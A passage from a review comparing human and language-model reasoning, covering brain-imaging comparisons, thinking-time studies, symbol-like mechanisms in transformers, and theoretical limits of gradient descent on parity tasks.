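All these experiments used short problems whose answers the researchers already knew. The monkeys judged colours in a fraction of a second and planned their drawings in a second or two. Even the people who worked out number rules knew there was a rule to find, and the researchers told them after each attempt whether they were right. A scientist may spend months on a problem without knowing whether it has a solution, and often has to decide which observations matter and when to give up on an idea.

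*Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* (Chau, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes an area at the very front of the human brain that other primates lack. People with damage to this area often do well on standard tests but have trouble in real life, where they must manage their own goals. This suggests that short tests miss an important ability. We can learn little about this ability from the monkeys, because they lack the area and the frontal pole was the only one of the eight regions in which Tian and colleagues found no clear activity related to the drawing task.

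Research that takes months also depends on notes, diagrams, equations and conversations, which preserve more ideas than anyone could keep in mind at once. Language could therefore be essential to science even if the brain's language network performs no logical reasoning. A reasoning model's written steps serve a similar purpose, but no one knows whether the brain processes that guide a long investigation resemble anything in the model.

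## Networks and brains compared on the same reasoning tasks

Since 2025, several groups have given people and language models the same reasoning problems and compared their internal activity, how fast they learned or how much effort they used. People and models can match on one of these measures and still solve the problems in different ways. For example, long multiplication and repeated addition start from the same digits and take longer for larger numbers, but they are different procedures.

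### Completing patterns of icons

Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, tested 25 people and eight LLMs on up to 400 puzzles each. Each puzzle was a row of eight icons that followed one of eight patterns, such as ABBACDDC or ABCDEEDC. A question mark replaced the last icon, and there were four options to choose from. The models received words instead of icons, as in "star star star guitar star star star ?", where the answer is "guitar", and had to answer without a chain of thought.

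People averaged 83%. The three largest models, with about 70 billion weights each, scored between 75% and 82%. The other five averaged less than 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

To test whether the models struggled with the same patterns as people, the researchers correlated each model's accuracy on the eight patterns with people's average accuracy on them. This ranked the models differently than accuracy did, because a correlation does not depend on overall accuracy. If people scored 90%, 80% and 60% on three patterns, a model that scored 50%, 40% and 20% would correlate with them perfectly. Phi-4 solved only 32% of the puzzles but had a correlation of 0.78 with people, while Llama-3.3-70B, one of the two most accurate models, had a correlation of 0.42. But with only eight patterns, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

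The participants also wore EEG caps, which record electrical activity from the scalp, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each time someone looked at an icon in the sequence, the researchers took the next 0.6 seconds of activity from 17 electrodes over the front of the head. They averaged these recordings for each pattern and used RSA to compare them with each model's activity on the words of the sequence. For each model, they used the layer whose activity best distinguished the patterns, chosen without using the brain data.

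| Frontal brain activity | Mean correlation with the eight models | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| While looking at the sequence | 0.609 | 0.010 |
| Just before answering | 0.162 | 0.226 |
| At rest before the puzzle | 0.024 | 0.453 |

The correlation of 0.609 means that two patterns that evoked similar activity in the models also tended to evoke similar activity in people. The eight patterns form 28 pairs, but the 28 distances between them are not independent, because each pattern contributes to seven of them. A standard test, which assumes independence, would give a p-value of about 0.0003. Pinier and colleagues instead tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight pattern labels to the brain recordings. About 1% matched the models at least as well as the correct assignment did, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

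The agreement between networks and brains could still come from something simpler than the abstract pattern, such as the number of different icons. AAABAAAB contains two and ABCDEEDC contains five, so a network and a brain that registered only this number would agree to some extent. The time people spent looking at each icon also varied with the pattern, and differences in looking time correlated with differences in frontal activity at 0.222. The researchers did not remove either influence.

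The low score just before answering is hard to interpret because one person's frontal activity in that period had no consistent similarity to that of the other participants, so there was no shared human pattern for a model to match. Even while people looked at the sequence, the correlation between one person and the average of the others was only 0.238. The models' correlation with individual people was only slightly lower, averaging 0.188, though it was far below their correlation of 0.609 with the group average.

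The comparison used the models' activity while they processed the sequence, before they reached the answer options. All eight models matched the brain recordings to some degree, including those that scored below chance. A network can therefore represent a pattern somewhat as people do and still be unable to complete it. The experiment is evidence that people and models represent patterns similarly, but it does not show how they get from the representation to the answer.

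### Learning the rules of new video games

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to scientific reasoning, because the players had to discover the rules themselves. In an earlier experiment, 32 people had their brains scanned as they learned simple games in which coloured squares moved around a grid. The colours gave no clue to what each square did. Each person played nine levels of six games, and later levels introduced new rules.

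Eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families played the same games from text that listed each object's colour and position. The models could learn the rules only in context, from a prompt containing their earlier moves and reasoning. Botos and colleagues compared them with two reinforcement learning agents, DDQN and EfficientZero, networks that train on the games. They also tested EMPA, a program that forms and tests hypotheses about the rules using a handwritten list of possible kinds of rule.

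The main measure was how many steps a player took to first win a level. The researchers compared the distribution of these step counts with people's by calculating how far, on a logarithmic scale, one distribution would have to shift to match the other. A distance of zero means the two are identical.

| Player | Distance from people's discovery times | Median steps to win a level again |
|---|---|---|
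| People | 0 | 32 |
| Reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 189 |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | 40 |

The reasoning models discovered how to win about as fast as people did, and most came closer to people's speed than EMPA did, although nobody had given them a list of possible rules. But this comparison includes only levels that the player eventually won. People solved 75% of their levels, compared with 11% to 65% for the reasoning models, 64% for EMPA and 28% for DDQN.

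People also played more efficiently after their first win, while some reasoning models repeated the exact route that had worked before, even when they had described a shorter one in their chain of thought. This repetition was rarer in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models, so it does not seem to be a fixed limit of the method.

Gradient descent trained both the reasoning models and the reinforcement learning agents, so the large difference between them can't be evidence for or against gradient descent in general. It is better evidence of how much earlier learning helps. The agents had to learn everything from the games, whereas the reasoning models had already trained on a vast amount of text, which may have included descriptions of similar games, and their prompt explained how grid games usually work.

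### What the brain scans matched

To compare the models with the brain, Botos and colleagues gave seven of them the game states that each person had seen. They turned off the models' reasoning and recorded each model's activity just before it would have begun to answer. They then used an encoding model to predict the person's brain activity from these recordings.

The best models' predictions correlated with activity in visual areas at about 0.07 to 0.10, while the reinforcement learning agents' correlations stayed below 0.015. Correlations were lower in frontal and parietal areas, but the reasoning models still did far better than the agents. Networks of the same design with random weights scored less than a sixth as high as the trained ones, so most of the match came from training. Even a correlation of 0.10 is weak, accounting for only 1% of the variation in brain activity. Much of the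 rest is noise in the scans, but the researchers could not easily estimate how much, since no two people played exactly the same game.

Botos and colleagues then changed what the models received, to find out which information produced the match:

- Shuffling the order of the models' recordings within a game, a level or even a single attempt greatly lowered the predictions. The match therefore depended on what was happening at each moment.
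- Adding hints about the games to the prompt made little difference.
- Cutting the history of earlier moves to a tenth of its length also made little difference.

The researchers concluded that the match reflected how the models represented the current state of the game, not how they learned or planned. This fits the strong results in visual areas, since the text gave the models the position and colour of every object. But the models had little opportunity to plan, because their reasoning was off and they had no move to choose, so the experiment could not test whether their planning resembled people's.

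DeepSeek V4-Pro played most like people, as measured by its discovery times, but a Qwen model with 35 billion weights best predicted brain activity in every group of brain areas.

*Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) used the same scans to test models that could see the screen. Two were vision-language models, which take images and text as input, and two were action models, which had further training in operating computer programs. Without any text prompt, the main model of each type predicted activity across the cortex with correlations of 0.029 and 0.027, compared with 0.013 for EMPA and 0.005 for DDQN. The advantage remained when the researchers reduced the models' activity to eight numbers per moment, the same as for EMPA, so it did not come from having more numbers to fit.

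Prompting the models to analyse the game or choose a move raised the correlations to about 0.047 and 0.045. The gain was 2 to 2.5 times as large in frontal, parietal and movement-planning areas as in early visual areas. This might reflect shared planning, or the prompts may have directed the models to the parts of the screen that mattered to the players. A prompt about only goals and hazards worked nearly as well as one requesting a move, which fits the second explanation.

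In a smaller test, Oota and colleagues compared a model's activity during its chain of thought with brain activity. The correlation was 0.012 at the last token of the reasoning, 0.031 at the final answer, and 0.036 when they averaged over the whole chain of thought. This test comes closer to measuring reasoning than the other comparisons do, but the result depends so heavily on which tokens the researchers use that it is weak evidence either way.

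### Thinking time and chain-of-thought length

Another approach is to compare how much effort each problem takes people and models. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues timed people on reasoning problems and counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought. The published version covered seven types of problem. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that for both people and models, arithmetic took the least effort and the ARC puzzles took the most. Fedorenko said that until recently she had thought neural networks that could reason were a long way off.

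Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and human response times averaged 0.57 within a type of problem and was 0.97 across the averages for the seven types. The correlations within types are better evidence, because the 0.97 rests on only seven points and the types differ greatly in difficulty. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that the correlations within types ranged from 0.34 to 0.89.

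Human response times and model token counts may correlate simply because long questions take people longer to read and lead models to write more. Henry Arthur tested this in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, using 160 problems in abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Participants read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events better explained what had happened in between. Response times correlated strongly with problem length (0.67). After Arthur adjusted for length, the correlation between token counts and response times was still 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models.

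People and models also made similar mistakes. On problems where DeepSeek-R1 chose the right explanation, 82.5% of people did too, compared with only 47.8% on problems it got wrong. The second figure is slightly worse than guessing, so some of the official answers may be debatable, which would make people and models seem to share errors.

It is less clear whether training models to reason produces the match. DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training, had a correlation of 0.20 with people's response times, not significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33. But Hu and Wang describe evidence that the type of training matters. Models that learned to imitate another model's chains of thought, instead of learning by reinforcement, had an average correlation with people of 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

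### Changing the amount of effort

Critics of the original study objected that models might write long chains of thought even when a problem didn't require them. Some models have a setting for reasoning effort, and Ivan Vankov and colleagues found that changing it had almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. Hu and Wang therefore tested two of OpenAI's models at low, medium and high effort on six types of problem. At every setting, the correlation across problem types between the length of the models' chains of thought and people's response times was about 0.89.

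But the setting barely changed the length of the chains of thought, and for arithmetic it made almost no difference. Hu and Wang infer that the setting only limits how long a chain of thought can get, while training determines how the model divides its effort between problems. This is plausible, but their test can't show that the match with people would hold if the model's effort changed substantially.

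The arithmetic results are more convincing. The models wrote more for the harder version of a problem, such as a sum with a carry rather than one without, in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying significantly slowed people down when the sums used digits but not when they used words, and the larger model showed the same difference. A tendency to write more for longer questions would not explain this, since a sum with a carry need not be longer than one without.

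Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, found a different problem with how much reasoning models use. They first gave 11 models tasks that repeated the same operation from 1 to 30 times. Chains of thought grew steadily with the number of steps in nearly every case. They then joined pairs of unrelated mathematics questions and asked for both answers. A model that used 600 tokens on one question and 900 on the other should need about 1,500 for the pair. On average, the models' token counts differed from the expected total by 32% to 53%.

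In one extreme case, DeepSeek-R1 used 1,197 tokens on a question about squaring but 817 on a longer question that included it. It was also less accurate on the shorter question (38% versus 50%). Some such cases must be due to random variation, because the same model writes a different amount each time and the researchers took only eight samples per question. Most of the 11 models were also small.

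Zhang and colleagues contrast this behaviour with people's, but they did not time people on the joined questions, and people might also rush the second question or lose concentration. The finding therefore shows that models allocate effort inefficiently, but not that they differ from people in this. Training also seems able to reduce the fault. After the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on examples whose lengths added up properly, its average miss fell from 53% to 31%. Its accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 47.6% to 52.4%, compared with 49.3% after similar training on correct examples of any length.

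### Similar difficulty without the same procedure

These studies give good evidence that many of the same problems are hard for both people and reasoning models. That is weak evidence that they solve them the same way, because a problem with more steps or more misleading clues is likely to be harder for any system. De Varda and colleagues accept this limit. In reply to their critics, they defended the match as a regularity worth explaining but did not claim that people and models use the same algorithm.

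In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) found that models tended to write more for the ARC puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But on the same puzzle, people spent about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, whereas models wrote more when they failed.

The records of people's actions suggest that some gave up early. In the fastest quarter of failed attempts, people typically changed 16 squares of the answer grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. When the models failed, their chains of thought contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than when they succeeded, even among chains of the same length.

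Wang had only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so the result compares different models rather than repeated attempts by one model. The pattern was less clear in a task about relations between items, where the models made few errors. Part of the difference could be motivation, since a person who gives up saves time, while DeepSeek's reward for correct answers did not penalise length. Even so, the same problems can be hard for both people and models while the two differ in what they do when they get stuck.

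People and LLMs also make different errors in causal reasoning. Suppose that either a burglar or an earthquake could have set off an alarm. Learning that there was an earthquake should lower the estimated chance of a burglar, but people typically lower it too little. According to *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, most LLMs do not share this bias and follow the stated rules more strictly. People seem to allow for unmentioned causes. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes a difference in method on a chequerboard puzzle. One person solved it with a short argument about the colours of the squares, while DeepSeek-R1 listed coordinates and checked possibilities for more than 7,000 tokens before reaching an abstraction.

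Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, argue that people and LLMs share mechanisms in everyday reasoning, and they question the assumption that people rely on abstract, principled models of the world. People and LLMs could still reason differently on other tasks, because a person may judge a familiar situation by its resemblance to earlier ones but work through a chequerboard puzzle step by step.

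Settling the matter would require comparing the intermediate steps. Botos and colleagues propose recording a model's activity while it plays and plans, and matching this to a person's brain activity during the same game. But the model will soon choose a different move from the person, after which the two are solving different problems.

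## Whether training produces symbol-like mechanisms inside networks

A network that solves a puzzle might be applying a rule or matching the puzzle to familiar examples. To tell which, researchers can change parts of the network's activity and see how the answer changes. Such experiments have found mechanisms in LLMs that work much like variables, although nobody designed them.

### A pattern of meaningless words

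Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave LLMs problems like this one:

- iac ilege iac
- ptest yi ptest
- ks ixe ?

The answer is "ks", because every line follows the pattern A B A. Other problems followed the pattern A B B, which would make the answer "ixe". The researchers chose the tokens at random, so word associations learned from text would not help. Gary Marcus and colleagues had used such patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn rules with variables. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, got 95% of the problems right after two examples, compared with the 50% expected from picking one of the last line's two tokens at random.

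Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which match queries with keys in parallel, each using its own weights. Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120 heads in total. As Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, one set of a head's weights determines which earlier word the information comes from, and another set determines what information the head passes on. A head can therefore find a word by its identity but pass on something else, such as the word's position.

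According to Yang and colleagues, Llama solves the problem above in three stages:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* work on the third word of each complete line. The second "iac" matches the first, but the head passes on the position of the match instead of the word. This labels the third word as A, meaning "same as the first". In an A B B line, the match would be with the second word, and the label would be B.
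2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* work at the end of the prompt, where the missing word belongs. They collect the labels from the ends of the complete lines. Both are A, so the heads predict that A comes next.
3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* use the label A to find the first word of the last line, and they copy "ks" to the output.

The second stage works the same way whatever the words are. The third requires variable binding, because the model has to track that "ks" fills role A in the last line. Yang and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that the model does this with a mechanism other researchers had found in LLMs, which attaches the same internal tag to two items that belong together.

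### Swapping activity between two prompts

The researchers tested whether these heads cause the answer by running the model on pairs of prompts and copying activity from one run into the other.

| | First line | Second line | Last line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 (A B A) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Prompt 2 (A B B) | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

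The two prompts have the same answer, and their complete lines end in the same words. Suppose the researchers replace a head's output at the ends of those lines in prompt 1 with its output from prompt 2. If the head represents only the word, nothing should change. If it represents the role, the A labels become B labels, and the model should shift towards "ixe", which is the wrong answer to both prompts.

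The researchers measured this shift using the model's scores for possible next words, before the model turns them into probabilities. If a swap changed the score of "ks" from 6 to 4 and the score of "ixe" from 2 to 5, the lead of "ixe" over "ks" would rise from −4 to 1, an effect of 5. Swaps shifted the answer as predicted for a fairly small set of heads in early layers and, when made at the end of the prompt, for other heads in middle layers. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the pattern the same and reversed the last two words, which changed the answer but not the role. This time the effects came from later layers.

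The researchers also disabled heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they instead disabled the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to lower the probability as much. This is strong evidence that the model depends on the high-effect heads for this task.

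The labels are not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs also carry some information about the particular words. But a program trained to identify the rule from these outputs using one set of words was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set. Part of the activity must therefore represent the role the same way for any word. Yang and colleagues note that people's reasoning also depends partly on content, so perfect abstraction may be too strict a standard for human-like reasoning.

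Of the 13 models tested, the nine newer ones were nearly perfect after ten examples and had all three kinds of head. The four versions of GPT-2 did poorly and had no clear symbol abstraction heads. The same three stages appeared when Llama completed sequences of letters or found synonyms and antonyms. However, the heads that mattered for synonyms and antonyms mostly differed from those that mattered for the other tasks. Llama seems to have learned the same strategy several times, whereas a conventional symbolic program would use the same machinery for every kind of symbol.

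### Training networks from scratch

The Llama experiments do not explain why these heads formed, because the model learned from a huge mixture of text. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from random weights only on this kind of problem. Most were transformers with the same design as the smallest GPT-2. Each prompt contained one complete example and the first two words of another.

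For every layer, Li and Webb averaged the network's activity at the example's third word over 1,000 A B A prompts, then over 1,000 A B B prompts. To change the rule in a new A B A prompt without changing its words, they subtracted the first average from the activity at the third word and added the second. If the averages were (2, 0) and (0, 2), activity of (3, 1) would become (1, 3). The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gave the answer the other rule requires. A high flip rate means the network represents the rule in much the same way whatever the words are, and uses this representation to answer.

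| What the researchers varied | Flip rate with little variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | Near 0% (200 examples) | 100% (100,000 examples) |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% (50 words) | Close to 100% (500 words or more) |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |
| Share of words tied to one role | Near 0% (all words) | 98% (no words) |

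The first result is unsurprising, because networks that saw only 200 examples memorised them and failed on new ones. The other results are more informative, because those networks could solve new problems of the familiar kind even when their flip rates were low. Pattern length might also have contributed to the difference between two rules and ten, since the ten rules used longer patterns of five words, such as A B C B A.

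In the networks with small vocabularies, the low flip rate rose sharply when training continued long after the network had learned the task, much like the late improvement in grokking. A far smaller transformer, with about half a million weights and a vocabulary of 50 words, had a flip rate of 96% when it first mastered the task, compared with 0% for the standard transformer. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution that the larger one learned first.

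### A shortcut that fails when roles are reversed

In the most biased training data, half the words appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. Suppose "cat" is an A word and "dog" is a B word. A network could learn to repeat the first word of the incomplete line when the example ends in an A word, and the second word when it ends in a B word. This rule would always work in training without requiring the network to detect that a word had been repeated.

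Li and Webb then exchanged the two sets of words. An A B A example could now read "dog cat dog", which ends in a former B word, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Networks trained on fully biased data with a vocabulary of 100 words still solved problems like those in training but failed the reversed ones. Networks with much larger vocabularies solved both kinds.

The success with large vocabularies is directly relevant to Marcus's doubts about neural networks. In fully biased training, no word appeared in the role it had in the reversed test, yet the networks extended the rule to these new pairings of word and role. The words themselves had appeared in training, so this is a weaker test than completely new words would be.

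### The same signatures without attention

Attention might already be a kind of built-in machinery for symbols, because it compares items with one another and separates the property used to find an item from the information passed on. Li and Webb therefore tested three versions of the transformer, each with one such feature removed. The first did not share feedforward weights across positions, the second used identical queries, keys and values, and the third replaced the usual comparison of queries and keys with a small network. The first two still had flip rates of 100%, and the third averaged about 90%.

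Li and Webb also trained multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of layers with no attention. These reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though they took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to master the task. Like the transformer, they failed the reversed test when the vocabulary was small and the data was biased. Li and Webb conclude that varied data, not architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms.

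This is good evidence that attention is not necessary, but the multilayer perceptron had some helpful structure. It represented a word by the same list of numbers at every position and used those lists again to produce its answer, so what it learned about a word in one position could help in another. The network that failed to copy the last digit of odd numbers had no such sharing, so Li and Webb's result does not overturn that example. Architecture can also affect which mechanism forms. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant and colleagues, 2025) found that recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and update a running state, could develop symbol-like variables for numbers, while shallow transformers learned very different solutions.

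The small transformers also reproduced only part of Llama's circuit. They had symbol abstraction heads, which work out the rule from the example, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads to apply it. Instead, the transformers kept the two words of the incomplete line in separate subspaces. Depending on the rule, later layers rotated these subspaces so that the output layer would read the correct word. Li and Webb suspect that networks need a greater variety of rules to develop the other heads. How the multilayer perceptrons solve the task is unknown.

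A high flip rate is also limited evidence of symbols, because with only two rules a network needs only an internal switch between "repeat the first word" and "repeat the second". The intervention would flip that switch as well as it would change a variable. A second task partly addresses this concern because it required the network to link items in pairs. For example, the correct answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". Changing the internal tag for the first pair into the tag for the second made both transformers and multilayer perceptrons answer with the other person's attribute every time.

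### Practice with many small languages

Varied training was also central to an earlier result. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) set out to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that networks lack systematicity. They trained an ordinary transformer with 1.4 million weights on 100,000 tasks, each with its own small artificial language. In each task, the network received examples of instructions with their meanings and had to interpret new instructions. The same word meant different things in different tasks, so the network could not memorise its meaning and had to learn how to pick up words from examples and combine them.

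The researchers tested the network and 25 people on a language that was not in the training data. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Blicket" makes an alternating sequence from the words on either side, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green.

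People answered 80.7% of the new instructions correctly. The best network from ten training runs was right 82.4% of the time when its answers were sampled from its own probabilities, and 100% of the time when it always gave its most probable answer. Its mistakes also resembled people's, but this is weak evidence because Lake and Baroni had added human-like mistakes to the training data.

Lake and Baroni also used a simpler form of this training for SCAN, a standard test in which a program translates commands into actions. In one part, the training data contains a single example of "jump", and the test includes commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A transformer trained in the usual way got 99.3% of these wrong, compared with 0.2% after the new training. But the new training failed completely when the correct output was longer than any in the training data, and also on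 new sentence structures in another test. They conclude that their method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if the instructions are new.

These results answer the part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that concerns putting familiar words into new combinations. They do not show that a network can build ever more complex structures, or that ordinary training would have the same effect. Lake and Baroni designed tasks that rewarded combination, so they still supplied some of the structure, through the data instead of the network.

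### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Another way to test for abstract rules is to change a problem's surface details and see whether a model can still solve it. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", most people change "i j k l" to "i j k m". Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat people on many such analogies. Critics replied that the model might have relied on similar problems in its training data.

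*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested people and language models on analogy problems, some of which reordered the alphabet or replaced its letters with other symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did much worse with the unfamiliar ones. Averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. On the hardest problems, both people and models did poorly with every alphabet.

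Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, answered that the models had trouble counting, not reasoning. They used a reordered alphabet that begins "x y l k w b f z t n" and ends "p d i c s e". If "b f z t" changes to "b f z n", then "p d i c" should change to "p d i s". In their view, the model must work out the letters' positions in the list to see that n comes one place after t. Other problems used a shift of two places.

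GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of these problems. When it could write and run code, it did about as well as people, and it used the code only to find the letters' positions. The same system solved 22.5% when the researchers told it not to run code. Writing out its reasoning helped somewhat, but it still did worse than people. In a 2024 preprint, Webb, Holyoak and Lu report that when GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a letter two places further on, it assumed the step was one place instead of using code to measure it, and got nine out of ten problems wrong.

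Lewis and Mitchell reject this explanation. Someone who understands what "next" means in the new alphabet can see that n follows t without numbering either letter. In their tests, GPT-4 named the next letter in a reordered alphabet without a mistake. Webb and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4 correctly identified the interval between two letters only 10.8% of the time. These findings are compatible, because finding the letter after t is different from working out how t and n are related.

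Counting is a plausible cause of many of the errors, but it is hard to treat as a separate skill, because recognising how two letters are related is part of seeing the analogy. Counting also explains less in another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests, in which the solver completes a grid of numbers. When they moved the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random place, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could locate the blank when asked, so it seems to have depended partly on the usual layout. When the researchers replaced the digits with symbols, neither people nor GPT-4 did much worse.

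Neither side tested reasoning models, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. But the dispute shows how hard it is to infer a mechanism from right and wrong answers alone, which is a good reason to intervene on a model's internal activity.

### Which side was right about symbols

Yang and colleagues think each side of the old debate was partly right. They agree with Fodor and Pylyshyn that abstract reasoning needs some form of symbol processing, but reject the view that designers must build it in. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, similarly argues that deep networks can support both graded, continuous representations and discrete, symbol-like ones.

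The evidence is stronger on where these mechanisms come from. Researchers already knew that a network could process symbols if it was built to do so. For instance, *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky et al., 2025) translated programs in a symbolic language directly into transformers, but did not address whether training would produce the same mechanism. Llama's attention heads show that training can produce at least a simple one. McCoy and colleagues caution that such structure might come from human text. This applies to Llama but not to Li and Webb's networks, which were not trained on human text, although people did choose the rules that generated their training data.

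The claim that reasoning requires symbols has less support. Yang and colleagues show that several LLMs use variable-like labels for certain tasks, but they don't show that other methods would fail. Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies solved new problems long before they developed such a mechanism. The labels in the LLMs also retain traces of particular words, and different attention heads handle different kinds of relation. This looks more like an approximation of a symbol system than the exact kind that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. Brains may use approximations too, and the macaques' reusable strokes suggest that brains can acquire symbol-like units through practice.

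These tasks are a fair test of whether a network can learn to use a variable without built-in machinery, since Marcus and his colleagues used the same patterns as evidence that infants can use variables. But the tasks are too simple to show whether an LLM's reasoning is symbolic in general. In the A B A problem, the model only has to decide which of two words to repeat. In mathematics, a variable can stand for an expression that contains other variables, and a proof may use the result hundreds of steps later. None of these experiments traced how a model keeps track of variables in such a proof.

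## What gradient descent can and cannot learn in theory

A mathematical proof can go beyond experiments on what networks have learned and show what a training method will never learn. Such proofs address three questions: whether any setting of a network's weights solves a task, whether gradient descent will find such a setting, and whether the trained network will also solve cases unlike its training examples. Sutskever's argument from the speed of neurons concerns only the first question. The network that copied even binary numbers fitted all its training examples but failed on odd numbers, even though some setting of its weights would have copied both correctly.

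### Finding a hidden subset of bits

Suppose someone secretly picks 25 positions in a string of 50 bits. A string is labeled "odd" if those positions contain an odd number of ones, and "even" otherwise. The learner sees random strings with their labels and must predict the labels of new strings. A network with one hidden layer can represent the right rule. But there are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 positions out of 50, and Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) that the gradient contains almost no information about which positions were picked.

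The proof starts from the fact that any two of these rules agree on exactly half of all strings. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 2 matches the parity of bits 1 and 3 only when bits 2 and 3 are equal. With odd written as +1 and even as −1, the rules are therefore uncorrelated, like directions at right angles.

With a squared error, a weight's gradient is proportional to the average of (output − target) × r, where r is the rate at which the output changes with the weight. The average of output × r is the same whichever subset is correct, so only the average of target × r depends on which subset is correct. That average measures how far r points in the target's direction. If r is scaled to length 1, the squares of its components along perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. With 1.26 × 10¹⁴ such directions, the average squared component is at most 1 / (1.26 × 10¹⁴), so a typical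 component is no larger than about 9 × 10⁻⁸.

Training has to estimate this tiny signal from a limited number of examples. On the same scale, the random error in an average over 1,000 examples is about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, roughly 350,000 times the signal. Reducing the error to the size of the signal would take about 126 trillion examples. A deeper or wider network would not help, because the argument applies to any architecture. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on randomly chosen subsets and found that they did no better than guessing once the strings reached about 30 bits.

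The examples contain plenty of information, because each label gives one equation about which positions count. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, can find the subset from these equations. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, note that the number of examples required grows only in proportion to the length of the string, and the number of operations with the cube of the length, which is 125,000 for 50 bits. Gradient descent fails because it averages over the examples and loses the separate equations.

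The limit therefore applies to ordinary training, not to every use of gradients. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent can learn parities if it uses small enough batches and starts from carefully designed weights, which don't depend on the subset. The counting argument also leaves open whether one particular parity, such as the parity of the whole string, might be easy to learn. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that gradient descent with slight random disturbances fails to learn even a fixed parity above some minimum size, at least in networks with one hidden layer.

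A brain that learned only from averaged, noisy feedback would face the same limit. People would be unlikely to find the subset behind a hidden parity by looking at thousands of labelled strings and waiting for an intuition. But someone who knows algebra could find it on paper by solving equations, and an LLM could write a program to do so.

### Teaching the intermediate results

The task becomes much easier if the training data include the running parity, which is the parity of the first two chosen bits, then of the first three, and so on. If the first four chosen bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the running parities are odd, even and odd. With these in the training data, the network has to learn 24 small steps.

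In the first step, the network must find two of the 50 bits, so there are 1,225 possible pairs instead of 126 trillion subsets. By the same calculation as before, the signal can be as large as 1/√1,225, or about 0.03, which is detectable with a few thousand examples. Each later step combines the previous result with one new bit. Even the last step has only 2,628 possible pairs, formed from the 50 bits and 23 earlier results.

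Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that a simple recurrent network can learn hidden parities efficiently in a similar way, by combining bits in pairs and then combining the results in pairs. During training, the network receives the correct earlier results, but afterwards it uses its own, which may be wrong. They showed that the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps. For example, if each of 24 steps is wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 2.4% of the time.

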